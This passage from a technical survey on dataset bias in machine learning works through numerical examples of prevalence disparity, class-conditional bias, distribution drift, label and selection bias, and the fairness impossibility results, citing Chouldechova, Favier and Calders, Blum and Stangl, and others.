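More X-rays from the same hospital would not help, because all the counts would grow in proportion. The hospital could learn a lot more by recalling 60 of the 600 women who had the shadow but no diagnosis and examining them with a more reliable test. None of the 60 should have the disease if the original diagnoses were right, but about 40 should if doctors missed half the cases. A second reading of the same X-rays would be less useful, because the new readers might make the same mistake. Neither check would find women who never had an X-ray. Finding them would require a survey outside the hospital.

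Experts can sometimes answer without new data. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the disparity will persist where the model is used, whether a known biological mechanism explains it, and whether a medical ethicist would accept using group information. A radiologist may know that the shadow is often harmless in women. But that belief may also be why colleagues overlooked the disease, so it is better evidence when it comes from studies that did not rely on the same diagnoses.

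No further test can answer the ethical question. Suppose patients in poor districts have worse outcomes because their hospitals are worse. A model that uses the district may predict accurately, but someone still has to decide whether using the district is acceptable. A dataset can also contain both legitimate and unfair causal paths, and Jones and colleagues knew of no image analysis method that could handle both.

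In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, Jones and Glocker (2025) hold that every remedy and every fairness metric depends on causal and ethical assumptions. They ask researchers to state these assumptions openly so that others can disprove them. They allow that standard tools may be possible in fields where datasets share a causal structure and the sources of bias are clear. Although a dataset alone cannot determine the remedy, adding 60 follow-up examinations sometimes provides enough information to do so.

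The primer also shows that the same cause can do very different amounts of damage. What a model learns is an average over groups:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z | X)

The last term measures how clearly the image reveals the group. If X-rays did not reveal sex, the model in the example would give everyone with the shadow the same score, 1,200 / 2,000 or 60%. If doctors had missed half of the women's cases, 60% would be closer to the truth for women than 40%, but it would be less accurate for men than a score based on men alone.

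Jones and Glocker tested this on eleven combinations of dataset and protected attribute. They changed 25% of the positive labels in one group to negative and checked the resulting models against correct labels. To measure how clearly the images revealed the group, they trained classifiers to predict it and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sex was hard to predict from retinal images (0.64) but easy from chest X-rays (0.98 and 0.99). Where the score was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. Above that, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy as the score rose.

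### Text without labels

Everything so far assumes that each record belongs to a person with a known group and outcome. But in the text used to train language models, a sentence can mention several people or nobody, and it usually has no label. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni et al., 2025) therefore sorts types of bias by where they can be measured. Hate speech and explicit stereotypes appear in single sentences. Other types appear only across a whole collection, such as differences in how often it mentions each group, or an implicit stereotype in which "nurse" occurs more often near "she" than near "he". The paper also lists label bias, which matters less when training uses no labels.

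They built a pipeline that addresses two of these types, unequal representation and explicit stereotypes. A language model first proposes words that refer to each group, and people check the list. The program then counts those words and computes a score, where M is the number of groups:

½ × Σ | group's share of the words − 1/M |

With two groups, the score is the distance of either group's share from one half. The collection they tested had 235,461 words referring to women and 592,243 referring to men, so women's share was 28% and the score was 0.22. Like the group size disparity of Pombal and colleagues, the score treats equal shares as ideal, although Görge and colleagues note that one could use population shares instead.

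Next, a language model looks for stereotypes, and the program removes the strongest ones. The last step rewrites sentences about the overrepresented group to refer to another group, for example by changing "he" to "she". A careful version, which checks grammar, facts and context, raised women's share to 42%, but it lowered the score for religion only from 0.41 to 0.38. Writers often mention gender in passing, but they tend to mention religion when it is the subject, so swapping one religion for another usually makes a sentence false or odd. A person checked 100 sentences about religion and found that simple swapping had handled only 6% correctly, compared with 46% for the careful version.

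Görge and colleagues tested whether cleaner text produces less biased models by giving three existing language models additional training on cleaned text. They also trained copies on uncleaned text, which many earlier studies had not done. On one benchmark, where 0 is ideal, the largest model scored −4.75 before the extra training, between −1.4 and −1.6 after training on the two cleaned versions, and −1.16 after training on the uncleaned text. Most of the apparent benefit of cleaning therefore came from the extra training itself. Results on the other standard benchmarks were mixed.

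A simpler test showed a clearer effect. The models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a ...", using ten occupations stereotyped as female and ten as male. The shares below are for the largest model and are calculated from the scores Görge and colleagues report.

| Gendered words in the completions | Before extra training | After uncleaned text | After carefully cleaned text |
|---|---|---|---|
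| Male share, occupations stereotyped as male | 79% | 80% | 53% |
| Female share, occupations stereotyped as female | 71% | 60% | 74% |

Cleaning nearly removed the stereotype about men's occupations but strengthened the one about women's. Görge and colleagues attribute this partly to rewriting in only one direction, from male to female. They also note that the extra text was tiny compared with the models' original training data, so training a model from scratch on clean text might work better. The pipeline correctly detected that the text mentioned women too rarely, and it largely fixed that. However, the models' stereotypes were associations between sex and occupation, and weakening the one between women and nursing would have required more sentences about male nurses.

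## How patterns in the data produce gaps in error rates

When the data differ between groups, a classifier's error rates can differ across those groups even if training goes perfectly. The simple calculations below show how this happens for prevalence disparity, class-conditional bias and dynamic bias. They assume that the labels are correct and that the groups are large enough for chance not to matter.

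### Prevalence disparity

Take a group of N applicants with prevalence p. It contains pN frauds, and the bank catches pN(1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. The number of honest people it flags depends on its precision, also called positive predictive value or PPV. At a precision of 20%, the bank flags four honest people for every fraudster, and in general it flags (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the flagged honest people by all (1 − p)N honest people gives the false positive rate:

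FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This identity comes from *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017). It holds for every classifier that catches some fraud, because it relies only on counts of people.

Suppose 20% of the applications that the example bank's model flags are fraudulent, and the model misses half of the fraud, in both groups. In group A, with 200 frauds in 10,000 applications, the model catches 100 frauds and wrongly flags 400 of the 9,800 honest applicants, or 4.1%. In group B, with 100 frauds in 10,000 applications, it catches 50 and wrongly flags 200 of the 9,900 honest applicants, or 2.0%. The bank can equalise these false positive rates, but then either the precision or the share of fraud missed has to differ between the groups.

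| Equal in both groups | What differs | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision 20%, false negative rate 50% | False positive rate | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| Precision 20%, false positive rate 3% | False negative rate | 63% | 26% |
| False positive rate 3%, false negative rate 50% | Precision | 25% | 14% |

When prevalence differs between two groups, a classifier can't have the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate in both. This is the best-known impossibility result in algorithmic fairness. The exception is a classifier that never flags an honest person, which few fraud detectors come close to. Its precision is 100% and its false positive rate 0% in both groups, and its false negative rates can also match, even if the bank misses a lot of fraud. The exception is usually described as a perfect classifier, which is stricter than necessary.

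Chouldechova wanted to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts use to judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk, while black defendants who did reoffend were about half as likely as white ones to be rated low-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that precision was the same for both groups. Both sides could be right, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants. With equal precision and equal false negative rates, this difference in reoffending rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Black defendants' lower false negative rate raises the ratio further.

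### Why the higher-prevalence group gets more false positives

The identity does not determine which measure will differ. In practice, the group with higher prevalence tends to have more false positives and fewer false negatives, because the bank applies one threshold to everyone. By Bayes' rule,

odds of fraud = p/(1 − p) × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common an application's features are among the group's fraudulent applications than among its honest ones. The first factor, the group's overall odds of fraud, is about twice as large in group A as in group B. An application from group A therefore needs a likelihood ratio only about half as large to reach the same threshold.

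For example, suppose the features can be reduced to one number, x. In both groups, x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for honest applications and on 2 for fraudulent ones. A bank that flags every application with more than a 5% chance of fraud flags group A above x = 1.47 and group B above x = 1.83. The false positive rates are then 7.0% and 3.4%, and the false negative rates are 30% and 43%. The example bank's false positive rates were 7% and 3%, so a difference in prevalence alone can produce a gap of that size.

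The gap exists here only because the model uses each applicant's group as an input. If the bank removed Z, leaving x as the only feature, both groups would face the same cut-off and have the same error rates, but their precision would still differ.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a simulation with 20,000 people in two groups of equal size but different prevalence. A given score meant the same risk in both groups. The group with higher prevalence had the higher false positive rate at every threshold. Pombal and colleagues found the same pattern when they added a prevalence disparity to real bank data.

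### How much room the impossibility result leaves

*The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) counted the combinations of precision and error rates that remain feasible if small gaps between groups are acceptable, instead of requiring exact equality. Many remained even when prevalence differed by 20 percentage points between the two groups.

When outcomes are rare, whether a gap counts as small depends on how one measures it. False positive rates of 4.1% and 2.0% are only about two percentage points apart, but one is twice the other, which fails the 80% rule. The bank can still pass that rule on precision, true positive rate and false positive rate at the same time. Suppose it catches 80 of the 200 frauds in group A and flags 240 honest people, while in group B it catches 50 of the 100 frauds and flags 200 honest people. Precision is then 25% in group A and 20% in group B, the true positive rates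 are 40% and 50%, and the false positive rates are 2.4% and 2.0%. But if fraud is equally easy to detect in both groups, the bank can only get these numbers by ignoring some of what it knows about group A.

Demographic parity also conflicts with equal error rates. The share of a group that the bank flags, or its selection rate, is

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

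where TPR is the true positive rate. If both groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by the gap in prevalence times (TPR − FPR). This is zero only if prevalence is equal or the classifier flags fraudsters no more often than honest people.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give the example of an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 33% would repay on time, compared with 10% of 2,000 young workers. In one scenario, the bank selects 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not, in both groups. This satisfies demographic parity and equalises the error rates, but it is no more accurate than selecting 30% of applicants at random.

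A bank that insists on demographic parity must accept a minimum number of mistakes. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the shares of wrong decisions in the two groups must add up to at least the gap in prevalence. This is because a group's selection rate can differ from its prevalence only through wrong decisions. For the mortgage bank, the minimum is 23 percentage points, and the mistakes may all fall on one group.

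Parikh and colleagues also used training to remove information about Z from a model's internal representation of each person. On Dutch census data, this cut the gap in selection rates from 30 percentage points to 1 but widened the gap in error rates from 5 points to 31. Removing the information only among people with the same label left the gap in selection rates at 27 points and reduced the gap in error rates to 3. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), removing the information in both ways at once when prevalence differs leaves nothing that helps to predict the outcome.

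All these results take prevalence as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) considers people who decide whether to follow a rule based partly on what is at stake for them in the classifier's decision. A decision maker can then influence prevalence by changing the stakes, and may be able to equalise precision and both error rates across groups. But if following the rule is generally harder for one group, this requires higher stakes for that group, which is hard to defend as fair.

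### Class-conditional bias

Now suppose fraud is equally common in two groups of equal size, at 1%, but harder to recognise in group A. Honest applications again centre on x = 0 in both groups. Frauds centre on 1 in group A and on 3 in group B, perhaps because fraudsters in group A imitate honest customers better. The likelihood ratio is e^(x − 0.5) in group A and e^(3x − 4.5) in group B.

Suppose the bank flags an application when this ratio exceeds e, which corresponds to a chance of fraud above 2.7% when prevalence is 1%. The cut-offs are x = 1.5 in group A and x = 1.83 in group B. The false positive rate is 6.7% in group A and 3.3% in group B, or 5% overall. The false negative rate is 69% in group A and 12% in group B. Honest people in group A are twice as likely to be turned away as those in group B, and the bank also misses most of group A's fraud. Precision is 4.5% in group A and 21%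 in group B.

The bank holds both groups to the same standard, because it flags people in each group at the same chance of fraud. A gap in error rates is therefore poor evidence of a double standard. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) describes the same problem in police searches. Two situations can have identical search rates and identical shares of searches that find something, even though the police discriminate in only one of them. In the situation without discrimination, innocent and guilty people are harder to tell apart in one group.

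Which group has the higher false positive rate depends on how strict the bank is, so the group whose fraud is harder to recognise does not always have higher rates of both kinds of error.

| Flag when the log of the likelihood ratio exceeds | False positive rate, A | False positive rate, B | False negative rate, A | False negative rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 3.3% | 69% | 12% |
| 1.5 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 84% | 16% |
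| 2 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 93% | 20% |

At 1.5 the false positive rates are equal, and above 1.5 group B has the higher one. When fraud looks much like honest behaviour, hardly any application provides strong evidence of fraud, so a strict bank flags almost nobody in group A, honest or not. More generally, if a group's frauds centre on d and the bank's cut-off for the log ratio is c, it flags applications above

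x = c/d + d/2

This cut-off is lowest, and the false positive rate highest, when d = √(2c), which is about 1.4 for c = 1. Making fraud much easier or much harder to recognise would lower the false positive rate.

The same thing can happen in real data. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) uses records from Broward County, Florida, where risk scores ranked black and white defendants about equally well but produced a much higher false positive rate for black defendants. The researchers then made the scores for black defendants less informative by averaging the scores of high-risk and low-risk people. With the threshold fixed at a 25% risk of violent reoffending, the false positive rate for black defendants fell, but it matched the rate for white defendants only when the scores were barely better than guessing.

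Pombal and colleagues found that the two error rates move in opposite directions under prevalence disparity, while both are worse for the same group under class-conditional bias. They held the overall false positive rate at 5%, and the example matches their finding at that rate. But if a bank tolerates only 1%, the last row of the table applies, and group B has more false positives and fewer false negatives. Someone who saw only those error rates might conclude that fraud is more common in group B, although prevalence is the same in both groups. Comparing prevalence directly is a safer way to diagnose the bias.

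Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, define separability using Chernoff information, which approximates how well the best possible classifier can tell two distributions apart. For bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, it equals the squared distance between the centres divided by 8, so it is 0.125 in group A and 1.125 in group B. They prove that when separability differs, the most accurate classifier for each group gives the groups different false negative rates, as measured by a standard approximation. Their main analysis assumes that positive and negative cases are equally common, which puts the best cut-off at a likelihood ratio of 1. At that cut-off, with bell curves like these, both error rates are higher in the less separable group. Fraud is rare, so a bank needs a stricter cut-off, which is why a gap can reverse direction.

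Error rates also depend on which class differs between the groups. In an exam-score example from Dutta and colleagues, qualified candidates' scores centre on 4 in both groups, but unqualified candidates' scores centre on 1 in the disadvantaged group and 0 in the other. The most accurate cut-offs are 2.5 for the disadvantaged group, where both error rates are 6.7%, and 2 for the other group, where both are 2.3%. Using 2 for everyone equalises the false negative rates but raises the disadvantaged group's false positive rate to 15.9%.

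In the fraud example, by contrast, honest applicants look the same in both groups. A shared cut-off of x = 1.64 would therefore give both groups a false positive rate of 5%, although the bank would still miss 74% of the fraud in group A and 9% in group B. Deleting Z would remove the gap in false positive rates here, but it widened that gap in the experiment by Pombal and colleagues. To predict the effect of unawareness, the bank therefore needs to know whether the honest applicants, the fraudulent ones or both differ between groups, not just that the dataset has class-conditional bias.

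### Drift in prevalence

After deployment, the applicants can change while the classifier stays the same. Suppose fraud in group A doubles from 1% to 2%, but fraudulent and honest applications each look the same as before. The bank still flags group A applications with x above 1.5, so the false positive rate stays at 6.7% and the false negative rate at 69%. Because more applications are fraudulent, precision rises from 4.5% to 8.6% and the selection rate from 6.9% to 7.2%.

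Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study this kind of change, assuming that P(Y | Z) can change differently in each group while P(X | Y, Z) stays fixed. They prove that each group's false positive and false negative rates then stay the same for any fixed classifier. For example, the false positive rate is the share of a group's honest applicants whose features put them above the cut-off, and neither the distribution of features among honest applicants nor the cut-off has changed. A classifier that satisfied predictive equality or equal opportunity before the change therefore still satisfies it afterwards.

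Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) had already noted this in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* and worked out how far demographic parity can drift. Each group's selection rate changes by the change in its prevalence times (TPR − FPR), so the rate drifts more when the classifier is better at telling fraud from honest applications.

The result does not apply to a bank that retrains its model. Suppose the new model learns that fraud has doubled in group A, and the bank keeps flagging everyone with more than a 2.7% chance of fraud. The cut-off for group A then drops from x = 1.5 to x = 0.8, which raises the false positive rate from 6.7% to 21% and lowers the false negative rate from 69% to 42%.

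Asiaee and Aryan also prove that demographic parity rarely survives a change in prevalence. If selection rates are equal both before and after, then

change in p_A × (TPR_A − FPR_A) = change in p_B × (TPR_B − FPR_B)

At the example's error rates, TPR − FPR is 0.24 in group A and 0.84 in group B. To preserve demographic parity, prevalence in group A would have to rise by 3.5 percentage points for every point it rises in group B. If prevalence changes in only one group, parity is lost unless the classifier is no better than chance in that group.

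According to a remark in the paper, demographic parity also still holds when prevalence changes by the same factor in every group, but this does not follow from the theorem. If prevalence doubles from 1% to 2% in one group and from 2% to 4% in another, it rises by one percentage point in the first group and two in the second. If TPR − FPR is the same in both groups, selection rates that were equal become unequal.

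Equal precision is also fragile, and the paper describes the condition for its survival only as a "nonlinear constraint". Writing precision as odds makes it simpler:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × TPR/FPR

Since the error rates stay fixed, precision stays equal across the two groups if and only if the odds p/(1 − p) change by the same factor in both. For a rare outcome such as fraud, the odds are almost the same as the prevalence, so if fraud doubles in both groups, precision stays nearly equal. The paper's remark about equal factors would have been close to right for precision.

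### The proposed correction

For organisations that have to satisfy demographic parity, Asiaee and Aryan propose a method that needs no labels from after deployment. It first estimates the new prevalence in each group. One way is to solve the formula for the selection rate:

new p = (new selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In group A, the new selection rate is 7.16%, so the estimated prevalence is (7.16 − 6.68) / (30.85 − 6.68), or 2.0%. Next, the method updates each person's probability of fraud by multiplying their odds by the ratio of the group's new prevalence odds to its old ones. For an applicant in group A, a 5% chance of fraud becomes 9.6%. Finally, the method tries a range of selection rates. For each one, it finds the threshold in each group that produces that rate, and it keeps the rate with the lowest estimated error.

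The estimate of prevalence can be poor when fraud is rare and hard to recognise. With 10,000 new applications in group A, the standard error would be about 1.1 percentage points, too large to tell 2% from 1%. In group B, where TPR − FPR is larger, it would be about 0.2 points. The paper reports good results from about 500 unlabelled people per group, but prevalence in its synthetic data ranged from 10% to 70%. Its other estimator uses the full range of scores and should do somewhat better, but its estimates can also be poor when fraud is rare and hard to recognise.

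In the main synthetic test, prevalence changed from 30% to 50% in one group and from 50% to 30% in the other.

| Measured after the change | No adjustment | New group thresholds only | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.7% | 81.0% | 81.0% |
| Gap in selection rates | 0.106 | 0.023 | 0.020 |
| Gap in error rates (both gaps added) | 0.029 | 0.149 | 0.152 |
| Gap in precision | 0.144 | 0.235 | 0.229 |

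The correction nearly achieves demographic parity but makes the gap in error rates five times as large, which again shows the conflict between demographic parity and equal error rates. A bank that cares mainly about predictive equality would do better to leave the classifier unchanged. Updating the probabilities also has almost no effect beyond that of choosing new thresholds. The update doesn't change how people rank within a group, so at any given selection rate the bank flags the same people with or without it.

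These tests do not show how often real changes satisfy the assumption. Asiaee and Aryan built the assumption into their synthetic data. For their census data, they resampled people within each combination of group and label, which also keeps the features fixed by design.

### Drift in the features

Error rates shift when the features of honest or fraudulent applicants change. Suppose the fraudsters in group B learn to disguise themselves as well as those in group A, so that their applications centre on 1 instead of 3. If the cut-off stays at x = 1.83, the false negative rate in group B rises from 12% to 80%. The false positive rate stays at 3.3% because honest applicants have not changed. If honest applicants in group A start using email addresses that look fake, and their centre moves from 0 to 0.5, their false positive rate rises from 6.7% to 16% while the false negative rate stays the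 same.

A change in who is assessed can have a similar effect even if the risk for any given set of features stays the same. Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) classify this as covariate shift in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* gives a hypothetical example in which prosecutors start charging more black people with minor drug offences. The new defendants pose little risk of violence, so judges release them before trial. The false positive rate for black defendants falls because there are more harmless people in the denominator, although nobody already in the system is better off.

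The table shows which criteria survive each kind of change if the classifier stays fixed.

| What changes | Predictive equality | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity | Equal precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the sizes of the groups | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Prevalence within groups | Survives | Survives | Survives only if the changes offset each other | Survives only if the odds change by the same factor |
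| Features of honest applicants | Can fail | Survives | Can fail | Can fail |
| Features of fraudulent applicants | Survives | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |
| Who applies, at the same risk for given features | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

Barrainkua and colleagues note that most real changes combine several types. Chen and colleagues looked for the dominant type in US census data from 2014 to 2018, using income above $50,000 as the label. Within a state, the label changed more over time than any of the features, but between states, features such as race and working hours differed more than the label. Assuming that features stay fixed may therefore be more reasonable when a model is used in the same place over time than when it is used in a new one.

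A bank can partly check the assumption that only prevalence has changed. If it holds, the error rates in each group should be the same as before. A clear rise in one of them means something else has changed too, so adjusting for prevalence will not be enough. However, because of selective labels, the bank can measure the false positive rate only if it accepts or investigates some of the applicants the classifier flags.

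## Proofs about which interventions undo which bias

The calculations so far assumed that the labels were correct and the records complete. If either assumption fails, a model can fit its data perfectly and still be wrong about people. In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2023) therefore imagine a fair world, described by an undistorted distribution P that satisfies some fairness criterion. The dataset comes from P_D, a distorted version of P. An intervention succeeds if a model trained with it on the distorted data is accurate in the fair world.

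The proofs cover two distortions, label bias and selection bias. Label bias changes recorded outcomes but keeps everyone in the data. One example is a US healthcare algorithm that used costs as a measure of health needs. Because the health system had spent less on black patients with the same needs, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Selection bias drops some people from the data without changing anyone's label. The Dutch tax authority, for instance, looked for benefit fraud with a model that relied heavily on tips from the public. If people were more likely to report foreigners than Dutch citizens, many Dutch fraudsters would be missing from the records.

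### Probabilities and odds

Suppose an employer has records on two groups of 1,000 job applicants each, and Y = 1 means a person is suitable. In each group, 500 people have a strong CV and 500 have a weak one. In the fair world, 400 of those with strong CVs and 100 of those with weak CVs are suitable. The records of group A are accurate. The table shows what two kinds of bias do to group B.

| Group B | Suitable, strong CV | Suitable, weak CV |
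|---|---|---|
| Fair world | 400 / 500 = 80% (odds 4) | 100 / 500 = 20% (odds 1/4) |
| Label bias: raters mark half of the suitable people unsuitable | 200 / 500 = 40% (odds 2/3) | 50 / 500 = 10% (odds 1/9) |
| Selection bias: half of the suitable people are missing | 200 / 300 = 67% (odds 2) | 50 / 450 = 11% (odds 1/8) |

Favier and colleagues model each bias as a weighted coin toss for every person, where the weight depends only on the person's group and true label. For label bias, let u be the share of a group's suitable people whom raters mark unsuitable, and v the share of its unsuitable people whom they mark suitable. A person with a positive label is either a suitable person who kept it or an unsuitable person who gained it:

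P_D(Y = 1 | X, Z) = (1 − u) × P(Y = 1 | X, Z) + v × P(Y = 0 | X, Z)

Within each group, the observed probability is therefore a linear function of the true one. In the example, u is 1/2 and v is 0, so every observed probability is half the true one.

For selection bias, let k₁ and k₀ be the shares of the group's suitable and unsuitable people who stay in the dataset. By Bayes' rule,

observed odds = k₁/k₀ × true odds

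The ratio is the same for everyone in the group. Here it is 1/2, so the odds fall from 4 to 2 for strong CVs and from 1/4 to 1/8 for weak ones.

Anyone who knew these constants could reverse either formula. Doing so would not change how people rank within a group, unless raters were wrong more often than right. The correction therefore amounts to choosing a separate threshold for each group, as Favier and colleagues note, and the hard part is finding the right thresholds.

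### What reweighing undoes

Reweighing multiplies a group's odds by a constant, which is what reversing selection bias requires. If each suitable person in group B counts twice, the 200 with strong CVs count as 400 against 100 unsuitable people, so the weighted share who are suitable is 80%. The 50 with weak CVs count as 100 against 400, which gives 20%.

Under label bias, only 25% of group B has a positive label, so each of these people must count three times to restore the true prevalence of 50%. Strong CVs then get a score of 600 / 900, or 67%, and weak CVs get 150 / 600, or 25%. The reweighting corrects group B's prevalence but leaves its scores wrong. An employer that hired only people who scored at least 70% would accept strong CVs from group A and reject equally good ones from group B.

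Kamiran and Calders' formula differs slightly because it gives each group the prevalence of the whole dataset. With selection bias, that is 750 / 1,750, or 43%. Both groups then get 75% for strong CVs and 16% for weak ones, so they are treated equally, but the percentages are a little too low. The formula corrects selection bias exactly only if the bias left overall prevalence unchanged.

Jiang and Nachum (2019) proved in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* that weights can undo label bias. Their result differs from the previous one because they assume a different kind of rater, who stays as close to the truth as possible while favouring one group by a certain amount. When the favouritism concerns how often each group gets a positive label, such raters multiply a group's odds of a positive label by a constant, as selection bias does. To halve the odds in the example,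 they would reject 17% of suitable people with strong CVs and 44% of those with weak CVs, whereas the raters in Favier and colleagues' model would reject half of both. Prejudice that mainly affects doubtful cases is at least as plausible as prejudice that affects cases at random, so knowing that the labels are biased is not enough to tell whether reweighing will work.

### Four combinations of bias and fair world

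The right intervention also depends on what is equal in the fair world. The groups may have equal prevalence, meaning that Y is independent of Z. Alternatively, under what Favier and colleagues call "We're All Equal", people with the same features X have the same chance of a positive label whatever their group, but prevalence can differ if the groups have different features.

| Fair world | Bias | Does the correct model meet the criterion on the biased data? | What the biased data must look like |
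|---|---|---|---|
| Equal prevalence | Label | Yes | Some single true prevalence must fit both groups |
| Equal prevalence | Selection | Usually not | Anything is possible |
| Equal treatment | Label | Yes | The groups' probabilities are linearly related |
| Equal treatment | Selection | Yes | The groups' odds have a constant ratio |

When both groups have the same prevalence and the labels are biased, an intervention that aims for demographic parity can find the correct model. The features are undistorted, so correct scores still average 50% in both groups. However, parity does not guarantee the correct model, because giving everyone a score of 50% also achieves parity, and so does promoting the wrong people in group B.

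Selection bias changes the mix of CVs. Group B now has 300 strong and 450 weak ones in the dataset, so correct scores average 44%, compared with 50% in group A. An intervention that closes this gap moves scores away from their correct values. If it adds six points to every score in group B, it will favour that group among real applicants. Favier and Calders (2024), in a follow-up also called *How to be Fair?*, state that the correct model never satisfies demographic parity in this case, but their theorem proves this only for features that help to predict the label and a bias that does not push both groups in the same direction. For example, if half of the suitable people were missing from both groups, the average would be 44% in each.

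With equal treatment, the correct model ignores Z under either bias, so the natural intervention is unawareness, which means training without Z. In the label bias example, a model without Z would average the two groups and score strong CVs at 60% and weak ones at 15%. These scores are the same for both groups but too low. If the other features reveal the group, the model does not treat the groups alike either. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) finds that numerical representations of text applications encode gender even when the text has no explicit gender markers, and proves that models trained on them must replicate the bias under certain conditions. The paper proposes using language models to score each application on a rubric and training on those scores instead.

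The last column of the table can be used to test assumptions. In one dataset that Favier and colleagues invented, the share of men with a positive label is 0% for bachelor's degrees, 75% for master's degrees and 100% for doctorates. The shares for women are 0%, 50% and 67%. Each is two-thirds of the men's share, as one would expect if raters had overlooked a third of the deserving women in an otherwise equal world.

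The data don't fit the hypothesis of equal prevalence with label bias. Random errors would have moved the men's rates away from 0% and 100%, so the men's labels must be correct, and 71% of men truly deserve a positive label. Raters can have missed at most a third of the women who deserve one, so the true prevalence among women is at most 41%. Real data seldom allow such clear conclusions, because the tests require accurate probabilities for every combination of features. Even when a dataset passes, more than one process could have produced it.

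### When a constraint recovers the best classifier

Correct decisions are easier to recover than correct scores. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) prove that training with an equal-opportunity constraint can recover the classifier that makes the fewest errors in the fair world.

They assume that the best classifier accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate η in both, with errors spread evenly over the people it accepts and rejects. Prevalence is then equal too. The data on group A are accurate. In group B, positive and negative cases enter the dataset with probabilities β₊ and β₋, and raters mark a share ν of the positive cases negative. Data are unlimited. If r is group B's share of the population, the constraint recovers the best classifier when

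(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first inequality ensures that the best classifier beats rejecting everyone, and the second that it beats accepting everyone.

The employer with label bias fits these assumptions, with η = 20%. The best rule is to accept strong CVs. But only 40% of group B's strong CVs have a positive label, so ordinary training produces a rule that rejects the whole group.

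| Rule | Errors by recorded labels | Errors by true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Accept strong CVs from group A only | 450 | 700 |
| Accept strong CVs from both groups | 550 | 400 |
| Accept nobody | 750 | 1,000 |

Equal opportunity excludes the first rule, because a classifier that accepts nobody from group B must also accept nobody from group A. That would cause too many errors in group A to be worthwhile. The second rule satisfies the constraint even on the biased labels. Raters overlooked suitable people at random, so the people still labeled suitable are representative of all suitable people in their group, and the rule accepts 80% of them in each group.

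This works as long as group A makes up a large enough share of the population. With two groups of equal size and η = 20%, it fails once raters mislabel more than 75% of group B's suitable people. If they mislabel 80%, accepting strong CVs causes 640 recorded errors, compared with 600 for accepting nobody. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one-third, recovery succeeds however severe the bias.

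Requiring equal false positive rates as well would rule out the best classifier, which accepts 20% of the people with negative labels in group A but 40% of those in group B, because many of those in group B are really suitable. Blum and Stangl also reject demographic parity under both biases, but their counterexample involves missing people. Label bias alone leaves the mix of CVs unchanged, so accepting strong CVs still satisfies demographic parity. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) derives an exact condition for demographic parity, which reduces to the condition for equal opportunity when nobody is missing.

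According to Blum and Stangl, reweighing recovers the best classifier under label bias alone, whereas Favier and colleagues conclude that it does not address label bias. Both can be right, because a classifier can make the best decisions even when its scores are wrong. Reweighing gave strong CVs in group B a score of 67% instead of 80%. Both scores are above 50%, the threshold that minimizes errors, so the decision is the same.

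When both biases occur together, reweighing can fail even at that threshold. Suppose 200 of 800 people in group B are suitable. Raters mark 100 of them unsuitable, and 400 of the 600 unsuitable people never enter the dataset. The recorded prevalence is 100 / 400, or 25%, which equals the true prevalence. Every weight is therefore 1, although half of the suitable people are labeled unsuitable.

In fraud screening, labelling honest people as fraudsters is the more worrying mistake. Swapping the two labels in the theorem shows that predictive equality then takes the place of equal opportunity, because the people still labelled honest are a random sample of the honest people in their group. But the assumption about errors cannot hold for a real fraud detector. Since errors are assumed to be spread evenly, at least a share η of every group is positive, so η cannot exceed prevalence. If 1% of applications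 are fraudulent, at least 99% of the classifier's flags would have to be right, whereas only about one in six is right in the example bank.

Sharma and Deshpande relax this assumption. They let the error rate vary between people, as long as it stays below some limit under 50% and prevalence remains equal. For arbitrary data, they let the classifier pass doubtful cases to a person, with a penalty for each. The constraint then recovers the right decisions on the remaining cases if, in the fair world, the best classifier of this kind satisfies equal opportunity on those cases. This would be of little help to a bank, because hardly any applications are clearly fraudulent.

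### Why fairness appears to cost accuracy

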